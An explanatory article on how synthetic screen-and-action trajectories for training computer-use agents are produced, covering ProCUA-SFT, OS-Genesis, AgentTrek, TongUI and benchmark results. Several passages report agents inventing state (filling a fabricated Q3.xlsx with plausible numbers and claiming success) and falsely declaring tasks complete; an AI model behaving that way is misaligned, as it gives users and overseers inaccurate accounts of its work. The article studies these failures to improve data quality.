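# Synthetic screen-and-action data for training computer-use agents: how it is made and how it fails

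## What is a GUI trajectory, and why generate one artificially?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and then moving the mouse, typing or tapping. Researchers also call it a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface, the windows, menus and buttons that people click on. Most current agents are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, including commands such as a click at a given pixel. Language models learned to write from the huge amount of prose already online, but there was no comparable supply of screens matched with mouse clicks, so developers have to create that data, and increasingly they automate the work.

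The basic unit of this data is a single step. Here is an invented but typical one, from the middle of a small office task in LibreOffice, a free office suite:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Export the open spreadsheet as a PDF into the Invoices folder. |
| Screenshot before | A spreadsheet window showing march.ods, with the File menu open |
| Thought | The File menu is open. The PDF option is under Export As, so I should open that submenu. |
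| Action | click(x=96, y=418, button="left") |
| Screenshot after | The same window, with the Export As submenu now open beside the menu |

A *transition* consists of the screen before an action, the action itself, and the screen after it. *Grounding* is turning "the Export As entry" into the point (96, 418). It is a separate skill, since an agent can choose the right menu entry and still miss it by twenty pixels. A *trajectory* is the instruction plus every step in order, up to the point where the agent stops. A *rollout* is one run of an agent on a task, and each rollout produces one trajectory. The *seed state* is whatever is on the machine at the start, which here is the spreadsheet and the folders around it.

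The set of actions is small. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve types, from clicks, drags and key presses to a final command that ends the task and marks it as a success or a failure.

### What the screenshot leaves out

In the example, the screenshot does not show whether an Invoices folder exists, or whether it already contains a file called march.pdf. On a website, the agent might not be able to see whether a login session has expired. A worse problem occurs at the end of the task, after the export finishes and the dialog closes. The spreadsheet window then looks almost exactly as it did before the agent began, so an agent that sees only the current screenshot could not tell whether to start exporting or to stop.

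*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time t the computer has a full state sₜ, which includes files, databases, application memory and the state of the network. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, usually a screenshot, and takes an action aₜ, which moves the computer to a new state. The same action can lead to different states because pages load late and interfaces update independently of the agent. Since oₜ leaves out so much of the state, the agent has to choose its action based on the whole history (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

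In practice, the model gets an abridged history, because screenshots take up much of its input and developers limit how many they include. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) keeps every past thought and action as text but only the most recent screenshots, and Wang and colleagues use three screenshots by default. The written thoughts therefore also serve as the agent's notes. If the agent read a price on a page ten steps ago and never wrote it down, it no longer has that information.

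### How a model learns from the record

The simplest way to use trajectories is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the recorded thought and action at every step. The training procedure adjusts the model to minimise this quantity, which He and colleagues state in a slightly longer form:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₙ log π_θ(tₙ, aₙ | I, Hₙ) ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and π_θ is the probability the model gives an output. The recorded thought and action at step n are tₙ and aₙ, I is the instruction, and Hₙ is the abridged history, which contains the earlier thoughts and actions plus the latest screenshots, including the current one. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, and E averages over the dataset. If the model gives the recorded output a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the total. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the step adds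 about 4.6, so the steps where the model gives the recorded output a low probability influence training most.

The formula has no term for success, so the model learns to reproduce a misclick in the recording just as it does a good click, unless someone removes the misclick first. During training, Hₙ always comes from the recording, but in use it comes from the model's own earlier actions. One mistake can then put the model on a screen unlike any in the data, where it is more likely to make another. Hu and colleagues cite the classic bound on this effect, which says that with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the total error can grow in the worst case as H²ε rather than Hε.

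*Reinforcement learning* (RL) has the model attempt tasks itself and scores each attempt, often only at the end. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

### Why human recordings are scarce

The obvious way to get trajectories is to record people. AgentNet, a dataset Wang and colleagues collected, shows how much work that takes. They wrote a program that ran in the background on annotators' own computers and captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of on-screen elements that screen readers use. They recruited annotators through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, got their consent, added layers of privacy protection, and gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites. They asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, rejected any with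 fewer than five steps, and had people check every task.

The recordings still needed a lot of processing. A single task can produce thousands of tiny mouse movements and key presses, which the team merged into whole actions. The team also had to choose the screenshot for each click carefully. A frame from the instant of the click may show the cursor already on the right button, which reveals where to click, so they used the last visibly different frame before the mouse started to move.

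AgentNet contains 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps, or roughly 420,000 steps in total. That is a lot for this field but very little by the standards of language-model training. Training on screens and actions alone had worked poorly, and people do not dictate their reasoning while they click, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the thoughts afterwards. This makes the dataset partly synthetic, even though it would normally be described as human.

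Cost aside, the most useful recordings are hard to obtain because they would show people doing their actual jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) notes that people rarely share such workflows in public, because they involve sensitive data and proprietary tools. Tasks also stop working over time. He et al. began with 2,111 web tasks from earlier datasets and could use only 1,326. The rest were out of date, or their websites had changed addresses, stopped loading properly or added checks that visitors are human.

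They ran OpenAI's computer-use agent 16 times on each of the 1,326 tasks and got about 21,000 trajectories, close to AgentNet's total, without human demonstrators. A stronger model used this way is called a *teacher*, and the model that trains on its rollouts is the student. Automation makes many attempts easy to generate but does not by itself supply new tasks, so these 21,000 trajectories contain much less variety than AgentNet's, which cover 22,625 separate tasks.

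In 2017 World of Bits, a project from Stanford and OpenAI, gave agents miniature web pages with simple tasks such as clicking a particular button or picking a date. By 2023 researchers were recording people using real interfaces. Mind2Web covered websites, with 2,350 tasks of about seven steps each, and Android in the Wild covered phones. Automated collection began to grow quickly in late 2024. AgentTrek had an agent follow written web tutorials, which produced 10,398 trajectories, while OS-Genesis had an agent explore an interface first and then derived tasks from what it had done. Of the eleven datasets Wang and colleagues compare, only these two have no human trajectories.

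### How good the agents are now

Four benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

- OSWorld (2024) has 369 tasks on a real desktop with ordinary applications.
- AndroidWorld (2024) runs tasks on emulated Android phones; according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), specialised agents have reached saturation on its simpler, single-app tasks.
- WebArena (2023) uses self-hosted copies of websites, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.
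- Online-Mind2Web (2025) sends agents to live websites, with 300 tasks.

OSWorld is the benchmark most worth knowing. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it scores only the final state of the machine, so an agent isn't penalised for taking a strange route. When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best model tested completed about 12% of tasks. Its makers released a revised version in July 2025, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes. The table gives results on that version from the company Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results as of 7 August 2026.

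| System | Tasks completed | Date of result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (a framework that can also act through code) | 90.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August 2026 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | April 2026 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | October 2025 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.4% | July 2025 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 26.6% | July 2025 |

The bottom rows help in interpreting research on training data, much of which uses open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters (the "7B" and "72B" in the names) because a university group can afford to train them. When such a paper reports a jump from 20% to 30%, the result is evidence of the data's value to that model, but it reveals very little about what the best agents can do. Size alone doesn't explain the low scores, since Holo3 has 35 billion parameters and scores 80.4%.

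High scores on OSWorld overstate how much work an agent can take over. A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades agents on more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, corrects for this more, with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is a reimbursement claim that requires the agent to read receipts, search email and a bank account, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the benchmark reports both the share of tasks with every checkpoint met and a partial score for checkpoints met along the way.

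Length alone makes a task hard. An agent that made a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps would finish about 74% of 30-step tasks, the usual length in the first OSWorld, and 5% of 300-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified and, at launch, 20.6% of *OSWorld 2.0*, with a partial score of 54.8%. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the trouble came from agents dropping stated constraints, missing new information and skipping checks, rather than from basic clicking. Agents did worst on tasks that depended on hidden state, which is the partial-observation problem again.

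Scores have risen fast since then. Claude Opus 5 leads the leaderboard on *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, with 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%. The same page also lists that model at the same effort setting with 31.4% and 68.3%, and the benchmark tracker Steel.dev attributes the lower pair to Snorkel AI's own run. The newest figures come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026. They are partial scores on the offline portion of a later version, OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Steel.dev points out that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report only an offline subset, so none of these scores can be compared closely with the earlier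 numbers. Still, agents that completed a fifth of these long tasks in June now seem to complete between a third and a half.

### Three choices

Producing trajectories requires choosing what software the agent will see, who or what will act in it, and who or what will decide whether the attempt succeeded.

The software can be live (the real program or website), a copy that developers build for training, or imagined. When it is imagined, no program runs, and a generative model, called a *world model* in this role, predicts the next screen after each action. An *executable environment* is software, either the original program or a copy, that runs and that developers can reset to a seed state. The actor can be a person, a teacher, or the model being trained. The decision can come from a person, a *verifier* (program code that inspects the final state), or a *judge* (a model that reads the trajectory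 and assesses it).

Two pipelines that run without humans differ in their environments, agents and checks. He et al. had OpenAI's agent act on live websites and asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to judge which attempts had worked; it passed 13,338 of the 21,000 attempts. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, had the model Qwen3.8-Max explore real open-source applications on isolated machines and write code to rebuild each one. Tests based on the original application's behaviour then scored each rebuilt version, and the team kept 35,000 high-scoring trajectories for SFT.

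The choices constrain one another; for example, the environment limits how success can be checked. A training program can't read a real online shop's order database, so a judge has to work out from screenshots whether the order went through. In a copy of the shop, a verifier can look the order up. A world model that draws only screens has no order to look up, so the judge must again rely on screenshots, which are now generated rather than taken from a real shop.

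## How does one pipeline turn a desktop into training examples?

ProCUA-SFT, a dataset that NVIDIA released in June 2026, contains 93,000 trajectories over 2,484 combinations of applications. The trajectories are split into 3.1 million single-step training samples. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the whole dataset without human demonstrations, using only Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight vision-language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

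They then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B for one pass through the data. Its OSWorld score rose from 26.3% to 45.0%, whereas training on AgentNet's human recordings lowered it to 10% or less. ProCUA has an advantage in this comparison because some of its starting desktops come from OSWorld itself. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that a larger model trained partly on a subset of ProCUA scored 47.4% on OSWorld, against 11.1% for its predecessor. NVIDIA also changed the underlying language model and much of the other training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from ProCUA.

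### Setting up the desktop

Each run starts on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated Linux computer running inside a bigger one. A setup configuration lists the files to copy onto its disk, the applications to launch, the browser tabs to open and any commands to run. These configurations come from three places:

- OSWorld's example configurations, minus those that need a Google Drive login. They supply variety, with browsers, terminals and office programs in different mixtures.
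- SpreadsheetBench, a collection of 912 real spreadsheets from online Excel forums. Some have more than 100 columns and 20,000 rows, and many have several sheets or odd layouts.
- Zenodo10K, about 10,000 slide decks from the research repository Zenodo, of which the team used those with a permissive licence.

The real documents matter because an empty spreadsheet supports very few tasks. It has nothing to total, look up or chart.

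People also tend to have more than one file on their desktops. Zenodo records which decks researchers published together, so the pipeline picks one such group, copies all its files to the desktop, and opens one, two or three of them (with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%). This allows tasks like comparing two versions of a talk or finding a deck by name in the file manager.

### Proposing a goal and checking it

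Kimi-K2.5 now receives the opening screenshot, the setup configuration and one instruction from AgentNet as a guide to style. It writes a goal and five yes-or-no preconditions that the desktop must meet for the goal to be achievable. The prompt varies with the source. For spreadsheets, it requires a goal that refers to visible columns, sheet names and data patterns, and that chains two or three sub-tasks, such as totalling figures across sheets and then charting them.

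Next, a separate prompt has the same model act as a judge. The model answers each precondition question using the screenshot and the setup configuration, and the pipeline proceeds with the goal only if every answer is yes. Otherwise, the pipeline feeds the questions and answers back into the goal prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Take a variation on an example from the report. The desktop holds one workbook, regional_sales.xlsx, and the model proposes "Open Q3.xlsx on the Desktop and add a chart of the revenue column." Three of its preconditions might be:

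| Precondition | Judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Does Q3.xlsx exist on the Desktop? | No |
| Is LibreOffice Calc installed? | Yes |
| Is the screen unlocked? | Yes |

The pipeline rejects the goal because of the single "no." The next prompt includes the fact that Q3.xlsx is missing, and the model might instead generate a goal to chart the revenue column of regional_sales.xlsx.

Without the check, the agent would look for Q3.xlsx and not find it. It might stop and report that the task is impossible, which would be useful training data. But it might also chart the wrong workbook, or create a new Q3.xlsx, fill it with plausible numbers, chart those and report that it has finished. Supervised fine-tuning would then train the student to do the same. Jung and colleagues warn that such tasks teach a model "to invent state". Nothing on the screen supports a thought like "Q3.xlsx is on the Desktop, so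 I'll open it." The student can predict that thought only from the instruction, so it learns to treat a file as real because the instruction mentions it. A user who later mistypes a filename could get a chart of made-up figures.

Jung and colleagues do not report how often unchecked goals are infeasible. Human reviewers judged 91 of 100 tasks sampled from a different desktop pipeline, *AgentSynth* (2025), to be feasible and realistic. At that rate, 93,000 unchecked goals would include more than 8,000 that are infeasible or unrealistic.

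The judge does not search the disk. It can confirm that Q3.xlsx exists if the setup configuration lists it, but it can't confirm that the workbook's fourth sheet has a revenue column unless that sheet is on screen. Even a check that inspects the machine misses some impossible tasks. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) let a model read files and run harmless commands before starting, and the model refused 20 of 27 impossible OSWorld tasks and no feasible ones.

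A bigger problem is that Jung and colleagues ran the loop on only "a portion" of the released data. The remaining goals came from a single attempt with no judge, and they do not give the size of either part. They call precondition checking critical in their conclusion, and their argument for it is convincing, but they report no experiment comparing checked data with unchecked data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

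### Acting and declaring success

Kimi-K2.5 then tries to achieve the goal. At each step it receives the current screenshot, the goal and an abridged history. It no longer has the setup configuration, so it has to find unopened files. It writes its reasoning, then a short description of the action, then code, usually a call to pyautogui, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. It also has two special commands. One waits for slow software, and the other, `terminate(status, answer)`, ends the run and marks it as a success or a failure.

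That mark is the only success label in the dataset. The model invented the goal moments earlier, so nobody has written a verifier for it. Jung and colleagues suggest that later users treat the label as a soft signal of quality. They describe only one filter for turning runs into samples, which removes those with missing screenshots, so the training data may well include failed runs.

An agent's claim that it finished a task can be almost worthless as a label. On 361 OSWorld tasks, an agent that Kumar and colleagues built on Qwen3.7-plus solved 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of those it claimed to have finished, so its claims added almost no information. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the figures were 32.1% and 44.9%. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports worse results on browser tasks that researchers had deliberately made harder. Four of six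 text-based agents ended nearly every run by declaring completion, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an Amazon order, received a forged success response, and stopped without checking the order's status. Kimi-K2.5 may be better or worse than these agents, but its labels need an outside check before anyone relies on them.

One alternative is to start from tasks that already have verifiers and keep only the rollouts that pass, as *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on 5,000 desktop rollouts from GPT-5.5 raised its score on the paper's lighter copy of OSWorld from 22.6% to 44.8%. That gain is similar in size to ProCUA's, with about a twentieth as many trajectories, but the student and teacher both differ from ProCUA's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The drawback is that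 someone or something has to write the verifiers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited theirs.

Checking ProCUA's runs afterwards would also take a lot of compute. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system that looks for evidence that each requirement of a task was met, using tens of tool calls and model calls per trajectory. For 93,000 trajectories, that would be millions of calls, roughly as many as it took to generate the data. The system also has to abstain when the recording holds no evidence. For example, if the agent saved a file and never reopened it, the screenshots may not show what the file contains.

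Jung and colleagues deliberately used Kimi-K2.5 for every role. A stronger planner might propose goals that a weaker agent couldn't carry out, while a single model is more likely to propose things it can do. They argue that this maximises the share of runs that succeed, but they don't report that share or compare the results with those from separate models. Using one model also means that the same error can recur in several roles. If Kimi-K2.5 misreads a column heading when it writes the goal, it may misread it again as judge and when it decides that the chart is correct. The goals also stay close to what one model tends to propose and treats as feasible.

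### Cutting a run into samples

The next stage, *prefix expansion*, turns a run of T steps into T training samples. Sample t contains the goal and the history up to that point, and its target is the reasoning and action that Kimi-K2.5 produced at step t. In a 33-step run, sample 1 pairs the opening screen with the first action, sample 20 pairs nineteen steps of abridged history with the twentieth action, and sample 33 has the `terminate` command as its target. The reported totals imply about 33 samples per trajectory, although Jung and colleagues elsewhere give a mean length of 29.7 steps.

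Each of these samples is one term of the sum in the fine-tuning formula. They have to be separate because the abridged history changes at every step, so no single recording of the whole run could match the model's input at each step. For instance, the screen that appeared after step 10 is an image in samples 11, 12 and 13 and is then dropped.

The 3.1 million figure therefore overstates the variety of the data. All the samples from a run share a goal and a set of files, and neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Long runs also supply more samples, with a 100-step run producing ten times as many as a 10-step run. Failed runs may be overrepresented as a result, since they were 2.4 times as long as successful ones in Kumar and colleagues' tests. If a fifth of ProCUA's runs had failed and the same ratio held, they would supply more than a third of the samples.

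Including the reasoning in the target seems to help, at least with a strong teacher. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from the GPT-5.5 rollouts, their student's desktop score dropped from 44.8% to 37.2%. With a weaker teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, the reasoning made little difference.

### Why the history must match

Each ProCUA sample includes at most the three most recent screenshots. A text block headed "Old steps" holds the reasoning and responses from earlier in the run. Kimi-K2.5 used this layout when it generated the data, and the trained model uses the same layout when it does actual tasks.

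One reason is that a model trained only on three screenshots and a text summary may do badly when given twenty screenshots and no summary. Another is that a teacher with a fuller history could use information missing from the student's input. Suppose Kimi-K2.5 had received every earlier screenshot and, at step 20, typed a price from a page it had visited at step 5. The training sample has only the three latest screenshots, so the student would learn to type a price that appears nowhere in its input, which is the Q3.xlsx problem again. When teacher and student get the same abridged history, any note the teacher relies on is also in the student's input.

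Other developers use shared code to keep training data consistent with live runs. Zhou and colleagues write a harness for each model, a program that prepares the model's input and carries out its actions, and use it for both training data and live runs. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) likewise uses one component to build messages for training and inference. That component keeps screenshots from the latest five steps, describes the previous five steps in text, and discards anything older except the task instruction.

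The exact number of screenshots seems to matter less. The *Mano Technical Report* (2025) tested zero to four past screenshots and found that two worked best. Zhou and colleagues found that the latest screenshot alone did about as well as four. The Mano team also compared two ways of formatting the same training data. A format that summarised older steps, used fewer images and added reflection on past steps scored 2.8 points higher than UI-TARS's multi-turn format, but it is hard to know which of the three changes helped because they were tested together.

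### Which trajectories to train on

Jung and colleagues also tested which kind of variety helps most. They chose training subsets in four ways from a pool of 111,862 trajectories, somewhat larger than the released dataset, and trained UI-TARS on each subset for about 700 steps. Three of the four methods used round-robin sampling, which sorts trajectories into groups and takes one from each group in turn, to keep common kinds from dominating the subset.

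| How they chose the trajectories | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Round-robin by application combination | 30.9% |
| No diversification | 27.3% |
| Round-robin by application combination, then by action types within each | 25.5% |
| Round-robin by action types | 24.9% |
| UI-TARS before this training | 26.3% |

They conclude that coverage of application combinations is the most important kind of diversity. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The gap between 30.9% and 27.3% is about 13 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and a score near 30% on 369 tasks has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. The combined method's result also doesn't fit their explanation well, since that method cycles through application combinations too and still did worse than no diversification. Perhaps balancing action types hurts performance by giving too much weight to unusual runs, or perhaps some of these differences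 are noise.

The ranking of the four subsets could also change later in training. The full training run lasted about 4,800 steps. Early in it, the model's score was 11.7%, well below where it started, and at 700 steps it had only just recovered. The test therefore compares how quickly the subsets get a model through that early dip.

Most of the data is fairly simple, even with 2,484 application combinations. Of 34,854 trajectories the team profiled, 73.9% used a single application, 18.5% used two, and only 0.9% used four or more. In the larger pool, 2,065 trajectories had a combination that occurred three times or fewer, so at least 689 combinations were that rare.

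Jung and colleagues drew each run as a graph, with distinct screens as points and the moves between them as arrows. In a sample of 5,000, the median run took 19 actions but visited only five screens, so much of the work was typing and clicking without changing screens. They call a run perfectly linear if every screen has a simple flow in and out, and 42.3% of runs were. Only 35.8% contained no loops, and 7.5% had more than five. Since more runs were linear than loop-free, some linear runs must contain a loop, which the definition seems to allow when an agent goes round a circle of screens once.

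A run that uses more applications does not necessarily contain more loops. In one example, the agent used a word processor, an image editor, the desktop and a terminal with only one loop. In another four-application example, it made ten loops because it kept returning to the file manager and the document viewer to fill in a spreadsheet with data from invoices. The dataset has few tasks that require this kind of repeated cross-checking.

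The team tried to produce more of them by giving the goal generator examples of runs with rare application combinations. The 353 new trajectories used 3.3 applications on average, compared with 2.0 in a sample of the main data, and switched between applications more than twice as often. The 2.0 average comes from a different subset and is hard to reconcile with the 73.9% figure, which implies one closer to 1.4. Jung and colleagues report no results from training a model on these harder runs.

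## Where do the tasks and demonstrations come from?

ProCUA's pipeline has one model look at a desktop, think of a goal and carry it out. The variety of goals is limited by what that model can think of, and an opening screenshot shows little of what the software can do. Other developers start with material such as random clicks, how-to articles, YouTube videos or runs that already succeeded. A training example needs a goal, screens and actions, and none of this material comes with all three for the new task. A model has to fill in what is missing, and the typical errors depend on which parts those are.

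| Starting material | What a model has to supply | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from exploring an app | The goal | A goal no user would have |
| Written tutorials | The screens and actions | Steps for an old version of the software |
| Screen-recording videos | The actions | A wrong click position or action type |
| Short tasks an agent has completed | One goal that covers them all | Parts that don't belong together |
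| Runs that people have checked | A new goal, and the actions after the branch | A goal reworded to match a mistake |
| A map of an app's screens | A goal that connects some of them | An instruction that reads like a list of screens |

### Exploring first and naming the task afterwards

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, reversed the usual order by acting first and working out the task later, which they call *reverse task synthesis*. It has five steps:

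1. A rule-based program works through the interactive elements of a phone app or website, clicking, typing and scrolling. It calls GPT-4o only to make up text for input fields. It saves every transition.
2. GPT-4o turns each transition into a low-level instruction. If a click opened a menu, this might be "click the dropdown to display options."
3. GPT-4o guesses a broader goal that the step could serve, such as "configure application settings."
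4. GPT-4o attempts that goal as an agent, which produces a full trajectory.
5. GPT-4o, now as judge, grades the trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, based on the low-level instructions and the last three screens.

The exploratory clicks only supply ideas for tasks, and the student trains on the runs from step 4. Sun and colleagues keep even the bad runs, because an incomplete run can still contain useful steps. They sample run i with probability Rᵢ / Σₖ Rₖ, where R is the grade, so a run graded 5 is sampled five times as often as a run graded 1.

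Their main comparison is with the approach ProCUA later used, in which a model writes goals after looking at the opening screen. These are the success rates for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Training data | AndroidWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 trajectories, goals from the opening screen | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| 1,500 trajectories, with extra goals of the same kind | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 trajectories, reverse task synthesis | 17.4% | 10.8% |

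The program explored environments built on AndroidWorld and WebArena themselves, so these scores don't show how well the student would cope with unfamiliar software. AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks in which the model has to predict the next action, is a better test of that because it covers 833 apps, only 20 of which the pipeline had encountered. Given only the overall goal, the student still did best, though by a smaller margin, scoring 44.5% compared with 39.4% for the best alternative and 28.9% without training.

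Sun and colleagues also tested the grading and found that weighting runs by grade worked better on high-level goals than treating all runs equally or keeping only the complete ones. Keeping only complete runs helped slightly with high-level goals but hurt performance on single-step instructions. In another test, GPT-4o carried out 500 tasks that people had written, and models trained on those runs did worse than models trained on the synthetic tasks. The human-written tasks came from a different dataset, and some didn't fit the apps and content on the test phones, so this result doesn't show that people write worse tasks. Models trained on the synthetic demonstrations reached a little over 80% of the success rate of models trained on complete human demonstrations.

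The weak point is step 3, because it is hard to tell from a single transition why anyone would make it. Opening a dropdown could be part of dozens of tasks. *AutoSurfer*, a system from Microsoft Research, derives tasks from whole navigation paths instead of isolated actions or page content, to try to avoid hallucinated and ambiguous tasks.

*GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses several steps, in each of which a program picks a random type of action and then a random element to use it on. A language model then proposes a goal based on the resulting screen, and an agent pursues it. The model suggests a related task in another application, and the cycle repeats. Afterwards, the model labels each step and describes the whole session as one task. The dataset has more than 50,000 tasks averaging 22.5 steps, compared with 6.4 for the trajectories in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

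That length is a bit misleading, because the prompts limit each new task to three actions, or two after a change of application, so a long trajectory is mostly a series of very short tasks. In one example, the agent opens the device details in a phone's settings, returns to the main menu, finds the emergency information and enters a penicillin allergy. Lin and colleagues present this as a valuable rare case. A user might want to record an allergy, but would have no reason to look at the device details first.

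The benchmark results are mixed. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 20.8% to 35.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test, and from 46.3% to 64.2% on GUI-Odyssey, a test of recorded phone tasks. But step success on AndroidControl's high-level tasks fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, and the paper's discussion mentions only a small gain in choosing the right type of action. For low-level tasks, the paper reports that 96.3% of steps succeeded but only 91.7% had the right action type, which should be impossible if a successful step needs the right type. These tests all score single predictions, so they don't measure whether the student finishes more tasks.

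### Following written tutorials

A how-to article at least has a goal that somebody thought worth explaining. *AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such articles in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. Keyword rules cut 20.8 billion entries to 68.8 million, and a small classifier reduced those to about 18.8 million likely tutorials. GPT-4o mini then rewrote tutorials into a standard form with a task, prerequisites, steps and an expected outcome.

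In the next stage, *guided replay*, an agent gets the tutorial and the website's address and performs the task on the live site. In one example, it finds a shop's return policy for men's football apparel. GPT-4o then judges the run from the task description and the agent's actions and reasoning. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' 84% of the time. From 23,430 tutorials, Xu and colleagues got 10,398 successful trajectories on 127 websites, at about $0.55 each.

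The tutorials clearly helped the agent. On 400 tasks, it produced 208 good trajectories (52%) with them and 63 (16%) with only the goal. Some of the difference comes from the web address, which meant the agent didn't have to find the right page. The rest presumably comes from knowing the steps, especially when a setting is several menus deep.

This gives the teacher information that a student may not have, which caused trouble in the earlier example of a price missing from the student's input. It is less of a problem here because a menu entry is in the same place for every user, so the student can memorise its location during training, whereas it could never predict a price specific to one session.

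Training on the trajectories raised Qwen2.5-7B from 3.8% to 10.5% on WebArena, whose sites were not in the data. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL on their data and Mind2Web's human demonstrations, separately and together, then tested it on kinds of websites absent from Mind2Web's training set. It got 42.1% of steps right with the synthetic data, 47.7% with the human data and 52.6% with both. About 1,000 human demonstrations did better than 10,000 synthetic ones, though the human data probably had an advantage because the test came from the same project. The gain from combining them suggests that the tutorials added something the human data lacked.

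Websites change, and an old tutorial may send the agent to a button that no longer exists. Replay offers some protection, because the run will often fail and the judge can reject it. These rejections reduce coverage, since the surviving tasks lean towards websites that have stayed the same. Coverage is also limited by what people write tutorials about, which rarely includes tasks like finding out which of two museums closes later.

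In *TongUI*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) skip the replay. They collect articles from WikiHow and Baidu Experience and videos from YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. For a video, speech recognition produces a transcript, a language model extracts the task and a rough description of each step, and an image-processing algorithm picks frames where the screen changed a lot. An existing agent, UI-TARS, then predicts the thought and the action from each frame and its description. Given a frame from a Word tutorial and the description "click the paragraph spacing icon," it would output the icon's coordinates.

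This method is efficient enough to produce a dataset of about a million examples across five operating systems and more than 280 applications. But the pipeline doesn't perform the clicks, so if UI-TARS picks the icon next to the right one, no wrong menu opens to reveal the mistake, and the student learns the wrong position. When UI-TARS fails to produce a usable action, the pipeline drops that step and splits the trajectory in two, which is one reason most trajectories have only one to three steps.

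Filtering removed a lot of bad data and kept 33% of what the team had collected. Five experienced researchers rated samples at 3.22 out of 5 before the last filter and 4.12 after it. These ratings measure how sensible an example looks, which is weaker evidence than seeing that a click worked.

The paper's larger gains are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues also trained on existing datasets and on the benchmarks' own training sets. A fairer baseline is the same 3-billion-parameter model trained on ShowUI, an earlier data mixture. Their model beat that baseline by 1.5 points on Android in the Wild, 5.0 on a set of miniature web tasks, and 8.8 on unfamiliar kinds of websites in Mind2Web.

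Screenshots in an outdated tutorial, such as one for an old version of Word, still match its instructions, so the example is internally correct even though the interface no longer exists. Zhang and colleagues argue that seeing several generations of a layout helps the student generalise, because the logic of a task tends to stay the same. This is plausible when a menu has moved, but less so when the developer has removed a feature. Comparing models trained on old and recent tutorials would be a good way to test the claim.

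### Recovering actions from video

Zhang and colleagues' labeller sees the screen before an action and has to guess what the person did. A video also shows what happened next, which makes the guess much easier. An *inverse dynamics model* uses both:

- An agent estimates p(aₜ | I, Hₜ), the probability of an action given the instruction and the history so far.
- An inverse dynamics model estimates p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁), the probability of an action given the screens before and after it.

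In the earlier spreadsheet example, the Export As submenu opens beside the File menu. An inverse dynamics model has to infer which action turned the first screen into the second, most likely a click on Export As. It can do this without being told that the user wants a PDF. In practice, such models often use several frames from before and after the action, which also lets them follow the cursor.

A small amount of labelled data can make a large amount of unlabelled video usable for training. Developers train a model on recordings in which software logged every click, then use it to label videos that have no such log. In 2022, OpenAI used about 2,000 hours of labelled Minecraft play to train a model that labelled about 70,000 hours of online video.

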